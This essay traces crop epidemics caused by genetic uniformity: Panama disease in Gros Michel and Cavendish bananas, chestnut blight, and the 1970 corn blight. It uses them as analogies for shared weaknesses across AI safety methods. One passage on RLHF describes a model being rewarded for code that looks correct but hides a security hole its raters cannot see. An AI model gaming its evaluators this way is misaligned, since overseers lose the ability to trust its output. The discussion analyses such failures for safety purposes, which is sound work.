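# Crop Genetic Uniformity, Epidemics and the Comparison with AI Safety Methods

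## How genetic uniformity makes a crop vulnerable, and the comparison with AI safety

A crop is genetically uniform when its plants share the same genes, either throughout or for one trait. Most commercial farming relies on this uniformity. Breeders select the best plants, seed companies multiply them, and farmers sow the result over large areas. Growing one crop variety across most of a field, country or industry is usually called monoculture, and the term can also describe relying on one method that widely. Monoculture gives large and predictable harvests, but it occasionally leads to an epidemic. A soil fungus ended the export trade in the Gros Michel banana, a single clone. In 1970 another fungus damaged the United States corn crop, because most of the hybrids in the fields had the same type of cytoplasm (the part of a cell outside the nucleus), known as Texas cytoplasm.

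People who worry about AI safety have borrowed these cases to argue that different products can share a hidden component, so that a single cause can defeat them all. Competing AI companies sell different systems but may train and check them with the same techniques and tests. If one of those techniques has an unnoticed flaw, every company that uses it has the flaw. The analogy is older than the current AI industry. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe it as a mainstay of writing on computer security, from which it spread to worries about software that screens job and loan applicants.

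### What makes a crop vulnerable

The definition of genetic vulnerability used here comes from the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). A crop is genetically vulnerable when its genes make it uniformly susceptible to a pest, a pathogen (an organism that causes disease) or an environmental hazard such as drought, "thereby creating a potential for disaster". The Council, which advises the US government on science, had warned about the narrow genetic base of major crops in 1972, after the corn epidemic. Its 1993 committee complained that people often used the term "genetic vulnerability" to stir up fear without saying what they meant.

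The risk depends on both how uniform the crop is for the trait that makes it susceptible and how much land farmers plant with the susceptible variety. A weakness shared by every plant across a continent threatens the food supply, while on a single farm it affects only that farmer. In 1969, two varieties of pea covered 96 percent of the land planted with peas in the United States, while the nine leading varieties of wheat covered half of the wheat land.

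For pests and diseases, the National Research Council adds two more factors: an agent that spreads easily and conditions that help it multiply. How a pathogen spreads matters a great deal. A new form of a soil fungus that seed does not carry may stay in a single field for decades. Powdery mildew spreads on the wind, and new forms of it soon overcome any single resistance gene that breeders introduce.

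How uniform a crop is depends largely on how growers multiply it. Commercial bananas and apples are clones, copies of one selected plant. Wheat pollinates itself, and a wheat cultivar (a named, cultivated variety) typically traces back to one plant. Breeders make a modern corn hybrid by crossing two inbred lines, so each plant carries genes from two different parents but is genetically identical to every other plant of that hybrid.

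Monoculture also affects how the pathogen evolves. A fungus in a uniform field has only one plant genotype to overcome, rather than the many in a mixed field, so any mutant that overcomes it can multiply on every plant within reach. Breeders call this the "breakdown" of resistance, which is a little misleading because the plant has not changed. Its resistance still works against the old form of the fungus, but natural selection has produced a new one.

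### Host, pathogen and environment

Plant pathologists teach the conditions for an epidemic with a diagram called the disease triangle, whose corners are a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and an environment that favours disease. An infectious plant disease needs all three together, so removing any one prevents it. *The Disease Triangle* (Francl, 2001) traces the diagram to a 1960 text by Stevens, though earlier writers knew the idea.

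Oregon State University's *Disease Triangle*, a teaching page for gardeners and growers, uses the example of *Phytophthora*, a microbe that attacks rhododendrons. A grower can plant resistant varieties to change the host, drain wet soil to change the environment, or treat the water to kill the pathogen before it arrives, and each measure works without the other two.

The area of the triangle can also represent the amount of disease if the length of each side represents the strength of one factor. A partly resistant host shortens one side and shrinks the area, and an immune host reduces the area to zero. Francl suggests adding time as a further dimension because the factors must all favor disease for a while before it appears, and the weather may interrupt and restore these conditions several times in a season.

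The disease triangle suits plants better than animals. Plants cannot move away from bad conditions, hold little heat, and lack a mammal's sophisticated immune system, so they depend heavily on the genes they start with. The triangle is useful for the comparison with AI mainly because it shows why a period without failures can mislead. Susceptible plants can look healthy in the field for years because the pathogen has not arrived or the weather has been dry, so a good record under those conditions is weak evidence of resistance. Likewise, an AI safety method may have a clean record because the circumstances in which it would fail have not occurred.

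### Diversity did not save the American chestnut

The National Research Council explicitly distinguishes genetic uniformity from vulnerability. A uniform crop can be uniformly resistant. For example, American breeders put certain combinations of resistance genes into their wheats, and when the Council's committee wrote in 1993, the country had seen no widespread stem rust epidemic since the late 1950s.

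In the opposite case, a varied population shares one fatal trait. The committee's example is the American chestnut, a genetically diverse wild forest tree with a native range of more than 800,000 square kilometres in eastern North America. *Cyto-molecular characterization of rDNA and chromatin composition in the NOR-associated satellite*, a study of chestnut chromosomes, reports that nurseries imported chestnut seedlings from Japan in the late nineteenth century, bringing in the fungus *Cryphonectria parasitica*, and that chestnut blight was first identified in 1904 at the Bronx Zoo in New York. By the 1950s the blight had killed about 4.2 billion stems between Mississippi and Maine, according to *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*. An estimated 431 million stems survive, mostly as small sprouts from the base of old trees, and the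 fungus usually reinfects them before they can produce viable seed.

American chestnuts had plenty of genetic variety, but almost none of it helped against the blight fungus. The American Chestnut Foundation's *Genomics Offers a Faster Path to Restoration* reports that Asian chestnuts evolved alongside the fungus and carry natural resistance to it. American chestnuts evolved where the fungus was absent, so nothing had selected for a defence against it, and their variety lay in other traits.

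It is tempting to picture a single bad gene here, as in the corn epidemic, and the National Research Council does remark that a shared susceptibility often comes down to one gene. Chestnut is messier. *Mapping QTLs for blight resistance and morpho-phenological traits in inter-species hybrid families* reports 31 regions of the genome, on 12 chromosomes, that contribute to resistance in crosses with Chinese chestnut. What the American trees had in common was the lack of an effective defence that takes many genes to build. (Not quite all of them lacked it. The American Chestnut Foundation notes that a few wild survivors pass on modest resistance.)

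Supplying a missing defence of this kind takes a long time. *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration* (2026) attributes the slow progress of a century of breeding to the complex genetics of resistance. For some years, adding a single wheat gene looked like a shortcut, because its enzyme breaks down a toxin that the fungus makes. Field trials then showed that trees with the gene had variable resistance and grew more slowly. In *Driving forward the restoration of an American icon*, Strauss and Slavov (2026) conclude that breeders may need to combine several added or edited genes with conventional breeding.

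AI developers could be in either position. They might share a part, such as a base model (the large, general model from which a company builds its products) or a supplier of safety tests. Or they might all be exposed to a kind of failure that none of them has encountered, and so none of them trains or tests against. Variety among their systems helps with such a failure only if some of the systems happen to differ in a way that protects against it.

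### Overall similarity and the shared trait

Genetic diversity can still protect crops. In *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, Gibson and Nguyen (2020) pooled 102 studies of parasites, a term they used to include disease organisms. In experiments, where researchers set the host population's diversity and controlled its exposure, diversity reduced parasitism by about 50 percent in crops and about 20 percent in other hosts. They had expected crops to benefit more because breeders tend to rely on single resistance genes of large effect and know a good deal about which cultivars resist which parasites. Whoever assembles a mixture can therefore choose cultivars that differ in their resistance.

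Surveys of natural populations gave less consistent results, with some finding much less parasitism in diverse populations and others finding much more. One explanation is that heavy parasitism can itself produce diversity, because parasites that attack the most common host lineages suppress those lineages and let rare ones increase. Surveys also measure variety across the whole genome, whereas parasites respond to particular genes.

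General similarity can still be a useful warning when nobody knows which trait will matter. The best evidence for this comes from dry beans. Adams, a contributor to the 1972 report, compared bean cultivars on 36 chemical and agronomic traits, then combined their similarity with the acreage of each to calculate an index of homogeneity for every bean-growing state. By this measure, pinto beans were the class at highest risk. Within five growing seasons, according to the National Research Council, a rust epidemic struck the pinto fields of Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk, and growers in the region lost 25 to 50 percent of their yield in 1981 and 1982. The forecast was impressive, but it is only one success, and the index could not have identified rust resistance as the missing trait.

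For AI, then, it is more useful to ask which component the systems share, and whether safety depends on it, than how alike the systems look. Counting products is also a poor substitute, as seed catalogues show. Very similar cultivars may be sold under different names, and when the National Research Council reviewed the subject in 1993, many corn hybrids with different names still depended on a few closely related inbred lines. Laboratory methods could by then measure the similarity between two cultivars with some precision, but these measurements could not predict susceptibility to an unknown pest. Similarly, an inventory of shared AI components could show where a common failure might start, but not which shared component is dangerous.

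Writers on AI have raised a similar concern. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes AI agents as having "shared DNA" when they are built on one base model, or on models with similar training data and techniques, and warns that such agents tend to have the same blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Research on automated decisions calls a related idea the "component sharing hypothesis". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it as the claim that organisations become more likely to reject the same people when they adopt the same base model or training data.

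### Why growers choose uniformity, and why AI developers might

Farmers and breeders have good reasons to favour uniform crops. A uniform crop ripens together and stands at one height, which suits machines. Processors want grain that is consistent from batch to batch, and shoppers want cheap food of reliable quality. The gains in yield are also large. The National Research Council cites studies that credit better varieties with about half of the increase in US yields of major crops over the previous 30 to 50 years. Breeders prefer to cross proven lines with one another because an exotic parent brings in unfavourable genes and breaks up gene combinations that took years to assemble. A breeder who is still making progress without exotic parents has little reason to use them.

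The risk hardly affects anyone's daily decisions. Farmers generally start to worry about vulnerability when yields fall, and they count on breeders to have a replacement ready. Even after Indian authorities took the wheat variety Sonalika off their recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust, farmers kept planting it over vast areas. It ripened early, its grain had a good colour, and it left time for another crop in the same year.

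The parallel reason in AI is that a good safety method should spread. If one company finds a training technique that makes its systems less likely to deceive users or help criminals, everybody is better off when its competitors copy it. Researchers partly choose their problems with this in mind. For example, the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a list of research directions by asking what work AI developers would find useful for the safety of future systems. Uniformity also has practical advantages. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using one base model for all the agents in a system is the status quo, because making the agents different takes resources and loses the easier maintenance and predictability of a standard.

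Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this incentive mathematically, using two firms that are hiring. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both kept their independent rankings. A developer faces a similar incentive, because turning down the best available safety method for the sake of variety gives it a worse system today, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

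This worry is called methodological monoculture, meaning that most AI developers rely on the same techniques for making and checking safe systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as judging an answer is easier than producing one, which may not be true of a long computer program with a subtle security hole. If the raters cannot see the hole and approve the program, training rewards the model for code that looks right. Two companies with different models, data and staff would both get this result if their raters had the same ability, and comparing their ratings would not reveal the problem.

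A second method does not automatically help. If a developer replaces the human raters with an AI model and that model also misses the hole, the outcome is the same. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) include this failure, in which evaluating a task is no easier than doing it, among the seven failure modes they compare across seven safety techniques. They also point out that if every technique failed in exactly the same ways, combining them would give no extra protection.

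## The Gros Michel banana and its replacement, 1890s to 2026

For about seventy years, almost every banana on sale in the United States was a Gros Michel, a variety with large bunches and a thick skin. *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação* (Soluri, 2008) traces the variety to about 1830, when a French botanist saw it in Martinique and took a plant to Jamaica. By 1926 the United Fruit Company, the American firm that dominated the trade, owned 650,000 hectares and had planted 70,000 of them with bananas, almost all Gros Michel. Over the next forty years a soil fungus drove the variety out of the export trade. The companies replaced it with another clone, the Cavendish, which a different form of the same fungus now attacks.

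### Why export bananas are clones

Wild bananas contain hard seeds. The edible kinds bear fruit without pollination, and over centuries growers probably favoured the plants with the fewest seeds. Gros Michel and Cavendish also have three sets of chromosomes instead of two, which disrupts pollen and egg cell production and leaves the plants almost sterile. Farmers multiply them from suckers, the shoots that sprout from a banana's underground stem, so every new plant is a copy of the old one. Mutations occur (a dwarf form of Gros Michel called Highgate turned up in Jamaica), but the plants otherwise barely change from one generation to the next. A plantation grown from suckers therefore lacks the varied offspring that sexual reproduction would produce, a few of which might resist a new disease.

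Sterility also makes bananas very hard to improve. In the 1920s, breeders at the Imperial College of Tropical Agriculture in Trinidad pollinated about 20,000 flowers. According to Soluri, they got fewer than 200 seeds, about 50 of them empty. Seventeen germinated, and five plants lived long enough to fruit. All the usable seeds came from crosses with seeded bananas, whose offspring might have seeds too. Breeders still want a sterile plant that fruits without pollination, but they have to make it from fertile parents that lack this ability, as *Banana breeding by genome design* explains.

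### How Panama disease kills and spreads

The fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* causes Fusarium wilt, better known as Panama disease. It enters the plant through the roots, grows into the vessels that carry water upwards and blocks them. The lowest leaves turn yellow, then brown, and buckle close to the stem. Over a few weeks the symptoms spread up to the youngest leaf, and a light wind can then knock the plant over. The fungus can survive in the soil for decades. Fungicides were never practical, because a single hectare contains more than 9,000 cubic metres of soil that might harbour the fungus.

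Plant pathologists divide the fungus into races according to the bananas it attacks. *Comparative analysis uncovers the limitations of current molecular detection methods* lists Gros Michel among the hosts of race 1, along with varieties such as Silk and Pome. Race 2 attacks cooking bananas. Cavendish resists race 1, so it could replace Gros Michel.

The fungus spread easily on large plantations. Soluri points out that densely planted clones presented few genetic or physical barriers to it. Plantation work also spread it through planting material, irrigation and drainage water, pack animals and migrating workers. Smallholders who grew scattered bananas among other crops generally lost them more slowly. Some smallholders in Costa Rica's Atlantic lowlands were still selling fruit after United Fruit had abandoned many of its farms there.

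### Sixty years of abandoned plantations

Overseers in Costa Rica and Panama first noticed the wilting in the 1890s. By 1910, growers blamed the disease for the abandonment of about 8,000 hectares in each country. It was by then known as Panama disease, after an outbreak in Panama's Bocas del Toro region. It spread through Costa Rica and Suriname in the 1910s, and similar epidemics followed in Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s and in Jamaica in the 1930s.

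An outbreak took years to destroy a plantation district. In Suriname, an operation of 4,000 hectares went out of production within eight years. Around Quepos, on Costa Rica's Pacific coast, the disease destroyed 6,000 hectares in 12 years. Plantations cost between $2,000 and $5,000 per hectare to establish at the time, so those at Quepos would have cost between $12 million and $30 million.

United Fruit held far more land than it farmed, so when a plantation failed, it kept ahead of the losses by clearing forest elsewhere and planting Gros Michel again. A plantation that would once have lasted 15 or 20 years now often lasted fewer than five, but for a long time rising exports hid this. US imports rose from 12 million bunches in 1892 to 65 million in 1929, while the disease was closing whole districts. The losses eventually showed in the company's accounts in 1932, when its new board cut the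 book value of its tropical properties by $50 million.

The people who lived in these districts could not leave so easily. *Altered Landscapes and Transformed Livelihoods* (Soluri, 2005) describes small farmers on the north coast of Honduras who lost their only outlet when a United Fruit subsidiary stopped buying fruit and ran its last train. Others tried to farm the abandoned plantations, but they risked eviction, and the companies might refuse to buy anything they harvested without permission.

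The company also tried to make the old land usable again. A survey that began in 1916 compared soils across its territories and found no consistent link between soil type and disease. Lime and fertiliser did not stop the fungus. From 1939 a company researcher, Vining Dunlap, experimented with flooding infected fields for three to eight months to deprive the fungus of oxygen. By 1953 the company had flooded and replanted about 5,700 hectares in Honduras, and by the mid-1950s such land supplied roughly half of its Honduran fruit. But flooding killed even more of the microbes that competed with the fungus, so the fungus that survived recolonised the soil quickly. Growers could count on only about five years of fruit before the disease came back.

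In 1940 a visiting British expert praised the Ulúa valley of Honduras as a model of permanent cultivation. The disease destroyed between 450 and 850 hectares a year there up to 1948, and losses rose to more than 1,600 hectares a year from 1949 to 1960. Soluri estimates that United Fruit abandoned at least 50,000 hectares on the Atlantic side of Central America before 1960.

### Why the replacement came so late

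Resistant bananas were available almost from the beginning. In 1910 an American researcher in Cuba recommended planting a Cavendish variety that farmers already grew and sold in Asia, Hawaii and the Canary Islands. That year United Fruit supplied Suriname with another Cavendish type, called Congo, but later told the Dutch government that it had no commercial future because it spoiled quickly and ripened unevenly. During the 1920s the company tested more than 150 varieties in a secret island nursery. It identified two of the Cavendish types that would later dominate the trade, but shelved the work because the fruit bruised too easily to ship without boxes.

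Gros Michel's thick skin and compact bunches could take rough handling, so shippers sent it to market as whole stems, without boxes. Wholesalers knew how to ripen it, and shoppers judged other bananas by its colour and taste. In the 1920s, companies shipped small quantities of Lacatán, a Cavendish type that ripened differently. A fungus also rotted Lacatán's stalks, so the fruit dropped onto the floor of the ripening room.

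Farmers could not change varieties on their own. In 1927, squatters occupied a diseased plantation that Standard Fruit, a smaller rival of United Fruit, had abandoned near La Masica in Honduras. 108 people petitioned the country's president to let them grow Lacatán there, and a supporter said they would gladly sell the crop to the company if it found a market. Purchase contracts made this kind of experiment nearly impossible. Under the contract that a United Fruit subsidiary offered Honduran growers in the early 1930s, according to Soluri, the company would buy only Gros Michel, and growers could sell only to the company. The company also had the final say in any dispute over variety or quality.

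Breeders worked to the same standard, in effect looking for a disease-resistant Gros Michel. The Trinidad programme produced two hybrids, I.C.1 and I.C.2, which resisted Panama disease through six years of tests. I.C.1 occasionally had seeds, and I.C.2 had small fruit whose taste and texture experts considered inferior. United Fruit's breeders made 14 seedless hybrids and rejected them all because none was as good as what the public recognised as a banana.

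United Fruit could be this selective while it had fresh land. It stopped its breeding experiments in 1930, when it had no reason to doubt that its land reserves would last for the foreseeable future. Growers in the British Caribbean had little spare land or capital, and Soluri thinks this helps explain why the British kept breeding bananas through the 1930s.

The first big change came in 1947, when Britain's Ministry of Food, which controlled all the country's banana imports after the Second World War, agreed to take Lacatán. American dealers had turned down the same fruit in the 1920s. Jamaica's banana plantings grew from 24,000 hectares in 1947 to 40,000 in 1953. Two British researchers noted in 1951 that I.C.2 would probably sell too, now that standards had fallen.

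Cardboard boxes made it practical to sell Cavendish bananas in the United States. In the late 1940s Standard Fruit was losing 10 to 15 percent of its productive land to Panama disease every year, and it had much less land to move to than United Fruit. It had been testing resistant varieties since the mid-1940s, and in the 1950s it started packing Cavendish in boxes on the plantation, which solved the bruising. United Fruit's older managers still regarded a change of variety as a betrayal of the company's standards. Its share price fell from about $70 to $15 between 1950 and 1960, partly because of Panama disease and partly because of a glut of fruit from Ecuador, rising costs and legal troubles. A new chief executive ordered more Cavendish in 1959, and by 1965 United Fruit had converted all its Central American production.

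That was 55 years after the recommendation from Cuba. Seed companies replaced the vulnerable corn hybrids of 1970 within a few seasons because they could return to an older way of making seed. The banana companies also had resistant plants, but they could not sell the fruit until somebody changed the packaging or the buyer's rules.

If AI developers similarly build their software, staff training and safety tests around one method, a sound alternative could look unusable for years because it scores badly on tests designed for the method it would replace. The banana companies saw their problem, and some of their scientists understood the remedy, but the companies put off the change because each year it seemed cheaper to carry on with the Gros Michel.

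### One clone for another

"Cavendish" covers a group of closely related clones, including Valery, Grand Nain and Williams. *Induction and recovery of copy number variation in banana through gamma irradiation* reports that the plants that replaced Gros Michel came from specimens in British botanical gardens and in United Fruit's collection in Honduras, and that laboratory propagation since the 1970s has kept the genetic base narrow. These collections saved the export trade, but the companies used them to find one replacement, which they then planted almost everywhere. Such collections later became central to crop policy.

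The new uniformity extended beyond exports. Ploetz (2015), in *Fusarium Wilt of Banana*, attributes about 45 percent of all banana production to Cavendish. Only about 15 percent of the world's bananas enter international trade (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues 2015, *Worse Comes to Worst*), so most Cavendish fruit must stay in the countries that grow it. A Cavendish failure would therefore affect many people who have never bought an imported banana. Local markets do have other varieties, but more than 95 percent of export production is Cavendish.

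Buyers then came to expect the qualities of Cavendish. United Fruit's breeders resumed work in 1959 and produced hybrids that yielded more than Cavendish but had a shorter shelf life. Soluri finds it ironic that some of them would have been acceptable before Cavendish raised the standard. In 1984, after 25 years without a marketable variety, the company gave its breeding programme to a Honduran research foundation. Cavendish had proved even harder to breed from than Gros Michel because it rarely set seed. Researchers in Honduras and Jamaica kept using Highgate, the dwarf Gros Michel, as a parent.

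Gros Michel did not become extinct, though popular accounts often suggest it did. Mother Jones' *Felix Salmon on the blight threatening world banana production* (2011), for instance, describes it as "wiped out". *Genetic Diversity of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense* reports a search for Fusarium wilt in seven coastal provinces of Ecuador, which found the disease only in Gros Michel, a variety farmers there were evidently still growing. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the fungus belonged to a single clonal lineage. Race 1 ended the growing and selling of Gros Michel on a huge scale, but both the variety and the disease survived where people grew it in other ways.

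### Tropical race 4

In 1967, two years after United Fruit finished its conversion, farmers in southern Taiwan found Cavendish plants dying of Panama disease. The cause was the form of the fungus now known as tropical race 4, or TR4. Lee (2026) recounts in *Banana threat* that farmers who knew little about the disease cut down infected plants, threw them away at random and replanted suckers from them, which spread the fungus. More than 80 percent of Taiwan's banana farms still have the fungus.

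Cavendish was still resistant to race 1, but it had never had an adequate defence against TR4. No one could have learned this from its good record in Central America, because TR4 was not there.

TR4 spread across Southeast Asia and then to the Indian subcontinent, the Middle East, Australia and Africa. It affected more than 15,000 hectares of Cavendish on the Philippine island of Mindanao in 2015, according to FreshPlaza's *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets*. Latin America and the Caribbean, which supply about three-quarters of the world's banana exports, stayed free of it for half a century. FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4* lists the first confirmed cases there as Colombia in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023.

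Ecuador, the largest banana exporter, detected TR4 in September 2025. A second case followed in the southern province of El Oro (Espinoza Gutiérrez, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*, 2026). In late September 2026, the authorities were still monitoring two outbreak sites in the province (Agualongo Cruz, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*, 2026). Panama was preparing for TR4 to arrive. *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (Newsroom Panama, 2026) describes a July 2026 drill in Bocas del Toro, the region whose outbreak gave Panama disease its name.

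There are only two outbreak sites so far, but race 1 also took decades to do most of its damage. Exporters now understand the disease and can quarantine a farm early, but symptoms usually appear only after the fungus is established in the soil. Companies also can no longer count on an unlimited supply of new land.

Genetic studies have begun to trace how TR4 spread. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* compared small DNA differences between samples and found that strains from Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam and the rest of the Greater Mekong region were very closely related. Samples from the Mekong, the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East fell into three distinct sub-lineages. This suggests that a narrow group of strains travelled long distances and then diverged slightly, but it does not locate TR4's origin more precisely than Southeast Asia.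 Ordonez and colleagues describe the epidemic as a clonal pathogen meeting a clonal plant.

### The resistant bananas on offer

The bananas with the longest record against TR4 come from Taiwan. Researchers there collected suckers from plants that seemed less affected, grew thousands of plantlets in the laboratory and planted the promising ones in contaminated soil. Farmers started growing the first successful selection in 1992, and six more followed. Lee reports 80 to 90 percent resistance for one of the best selections and 70 percent for a new type that the institute developed from Williams in 2025. Scientists have recently linked the resistance to the loss of certain genes. The selections show that even a clone produces a little useful variation, though finding it can require testing thousands of plants.

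Chinese scientists have developed a variety called Zhongre No. 1, which resists TR4 but is not immune to it. Matheus Lima, quoted in FreshPlaza, warns that such plants can still become infected and spread the pathogen. A farmer might therefore harvest a reasonable crop from them while the fungus builds up in the soil and threatens a neighbour's ordinary Cavendish.

Stronger resistance exists in wild bananas. *Genetic Mapping, Candidate Gene Identification and Marker Validation for Host Plant Resistance* looked for the genes responsible in *Musa acuminata* ssp. *malaccensis*, a wild subspecies, and tested genetic markers for them. With reliable markers, breeders could screen seedlings without waiting to see which ones the fungus kills. They would still have to breed a seedless fruit that ships and ripens much like Cavendish, and earlier hybrids failed at this step.

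A resistant banana that meets every commercial requirement would itself be a clone, and companies would have the same reasons as before to plant it everywhere. Exporters could therefore still depend on a single clone, as they did in 1965. Some farmers in Indonesia already take a different approach, planting coffee and cocoa among their bananas to slow the spread of TR4.

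## The Texas cytoplasm and the corn blight of 1970

American corn in 1970 was far more varied than export bananas, which share every gene, because seed companies sold many hybrids with different parents. But 85 to 90 percent of the crop had the same cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons. That cytoplasm came from sterile plants found in Texas, and it made corn highly sensitive to a toxin from a new race of a known fungus. In 1970 the fungus spread from Florida to Canada in about six months, and the country's harvest fell roughly 15 percent short of the forecast. By 1972 seed companies had replaced the cytoplasm, and the average yield was a record.

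### How seed companies make hybrid corn

A corn plant's male flowers are in the tassel at the top, and its female flowers are on the ears lower down, where silks catch the tassel's pollen. Until the 1920s, American farmers let the wind pollinate their corn. Hybrids then replaced these open-pollinated varieties, and by the end of the 1930s they filled the whole Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

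To produce a hybrid, a breeder first develops inbred lines by pollinating plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. Inbred plants are usually small and weak, but crossing two well-chosen lines gives vigorous, high-yielding offspring. The seed company plants the two lines in neighbouring rows, and workers pull the tassels off the mother plants by hand before the tassels open. The mother plants can then receive pollen only from the father rows, so all their kernels are hybrid seed. Companies also crossed two hybrids to make a "double cross", which has four inbred grandparents. Farmers buy new seed every year because the next generation of a hybrid is uneven and yields less.

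Detasseling takes a large workforce for a few weeks each summer, and a mother line that made no pollen would not need it. In the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf, at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, found such plants in a variety called Mexican June and in two varieties derived from it. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, a note in a newsletter for corn geneticists, compares the Texas plants with sterile corn from two other sources and tentatively rates the Texas type as the most completely sterile.

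The sterility came from the cytoplasm, which a plant inherits from its mother, so breeders could transfer the sterility to almost any inbred line. They pollinated a Texas plant with the line they wanted to convert, then pollinated the offspring with the same line, repeating this for several generations. The first cross leaves half of the Texas plant's nuclear genes, and each repeat halves the remainder on average, so after *n* repeats the expected share is (1/2)^(n+1). The cytoplasm is not diluted, because the pollen contributes practically none of it. *Cytoplasmic male-sterility* describes work on ten Brazilian inbred lines that went through a first cross and three repeats. On average, the converted lines would have kept about 6 percent of the Texas plant's nuclear genes and all of its cytoplasm.

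This solved the seed company's problem but created one for the farmer, whose corn needs pollen to form kernels. Companies usually chose a father line with restorer genes, nuclear genes that make plants with Texas cytoplasm fertile again. Two of them, *Rf1* and *Rf2a*, have to act together. According to *What Does the Molecular Genetics of Different Types of Restorer-of-Fertility Genes Imply?*, *Rf2a* works without changing the protein that the sterility gene makes. A restored plant could therefore look normal and shed pollen while its mitochondria still contained that protein. Companies could also mix in some seed made by detasseling, so that enough plants shed pollen to fertilize the whole field.

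Restorers for the Texas type were fairly rare. *Restoration of fertility to cytoplasmic male-sterile corn* reports that few of the 42 inbred lines breeders tested restored its fertility, whereas all 250 lines in an earlier test had restored another sterile type. This was partly an advantage for seed producers, since a mother line should stay sterile. The Texas type also stayed sterile in hot weather, when other types could lose their sterility, which Shike's *When the Corn Died* gives as the reason for its popularity. From the early 1960s seed companies used it widely to cut their costs. Each company could make this choice independently by picking the type that worked best.

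The method also left the companies able to return to normal cytoplasm. A male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so a company multiplies it with pollen from a fertile line that has the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. Anyone who maintained a Texas version of an inbred line therefore needed the normal version as well.

### Many hybrids, one cytoplasm

In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote that the country's corn hybrids varied genetically because breeders used many inbred lines, but that the crop's cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". A farmer could buy hybrids from three companies, with different heights, ripening times and yields, and still have Texas cytoplasm in every field. This was possible because breeders converted lines to Texas cytoplasm by repeated crossing, which replaced the cytoplasm and left the rest of each line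 almost unchanged.

American corn in 1970 had a good deal of diversity in its named varieties and nuclear genes, although most plants shared the trait that made them vulnerable to the blight. Popular accounts tend to miss this diversity. Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, for example, describes the Texas type as a particular variety that formed the genetic basis of up to 90 percent of the country's corn. The National Academy of Sciences' 1972 report on the epidemic similarly compared America's corn plants to identical twins, which was accurate for the shared trait but quite wrong about the rest of the plant.

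J. Artie Browning, a pathologist at Iowa State University, counted 46 million acres (about 19 million hectares) of Texas-cytoplasm corn in 1970. He compared this acreage to a dry prairie waiting for a spark, as quoted in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reprinted chapter of a 1985 book.

### How one gene caused both sterility and disease

The weakness was in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a small set of their own genes. At some point, parts of two mitochondrial genes, *atp6* and *rrn26*, had joined to form a new gene called T-*urf13*. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, about 88 percent of the new gene's sequence came from a part of *rrn26* that normally codes for no protein. The new gene codes for URF13, a small protein that sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria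 and is found only in corn with Texas cytoplasm.

Researchers have linked URF13 to male sterility but do not know exactly how it causes the sterility. In sterile plants, the mitochondria degenerate in the layer of cells that nourishes the developing pollen. The plants otherwise grow well, so seed companies could use them.

The link with disease is better understood. The new race of the fungus, race T, makes T-toxin. When the toxin binds to URF13, the protein forms pores in the mitochondrial membrane. A working mitochondrion uses an electrical difference across this membrane to produce energy. The pores eliminate that difference and the cell dies, as *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* describes. The fungus then feeds on the dead tissue. The same gene caused both sterility and sensitivity to the toxin, so breeders who selected for sterility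 unknowingly selected for sensitivity too. The plants were also sensitive to methomyl, an insecticide.

Wu, Oide and colleagues (2012), in *ChLae1 and ChVel1 Regulate T-toxin Production, Virulence, Oxidative Stress Response, and Development*, tested for T-toxin using *E. coli* bacteria that carried the gene for URF13. They spread the bacteria on plates and placed small plugs of fungus on top. Race T killed the bacteria around it and left a clear halo, while race O, the older form of the fungus, left none. A bacterium has little else in common with a corn plant, so the protein alone is enough to make a cell vulnerable to the toxin.

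Race T also infects corn with normal cytoplasm, but far less severely, and race O had caused mild disease in American corn for decades. Crop Protection Network's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight of Corn* (2019) notes that race O normally attacks only the leaves, whereas race T also attacks the stalks, husks, ears and cobs. Race T is much worse for a farmer because it can destroy the grain and weaken the stalk until the plant falls over.

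### Where race T came from

In September 1970, the US Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, told President Nixon that "an unforeseen mutation" in the fungus was to blame. Many later accounts also call it a mutation, but genetic studies have since found a bigger change than that word suggests. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, place the ten known toxin genes at two sites on different chromosomes, six at one and four at the other. Together the genes take up about 30,000 letters of DNA, scattered through some 844,000 letters that race T has and race O lacks. Most of the rest is repetitive and contains no genes. Two chromosomes had also exchanged pieces at exactly these sites.

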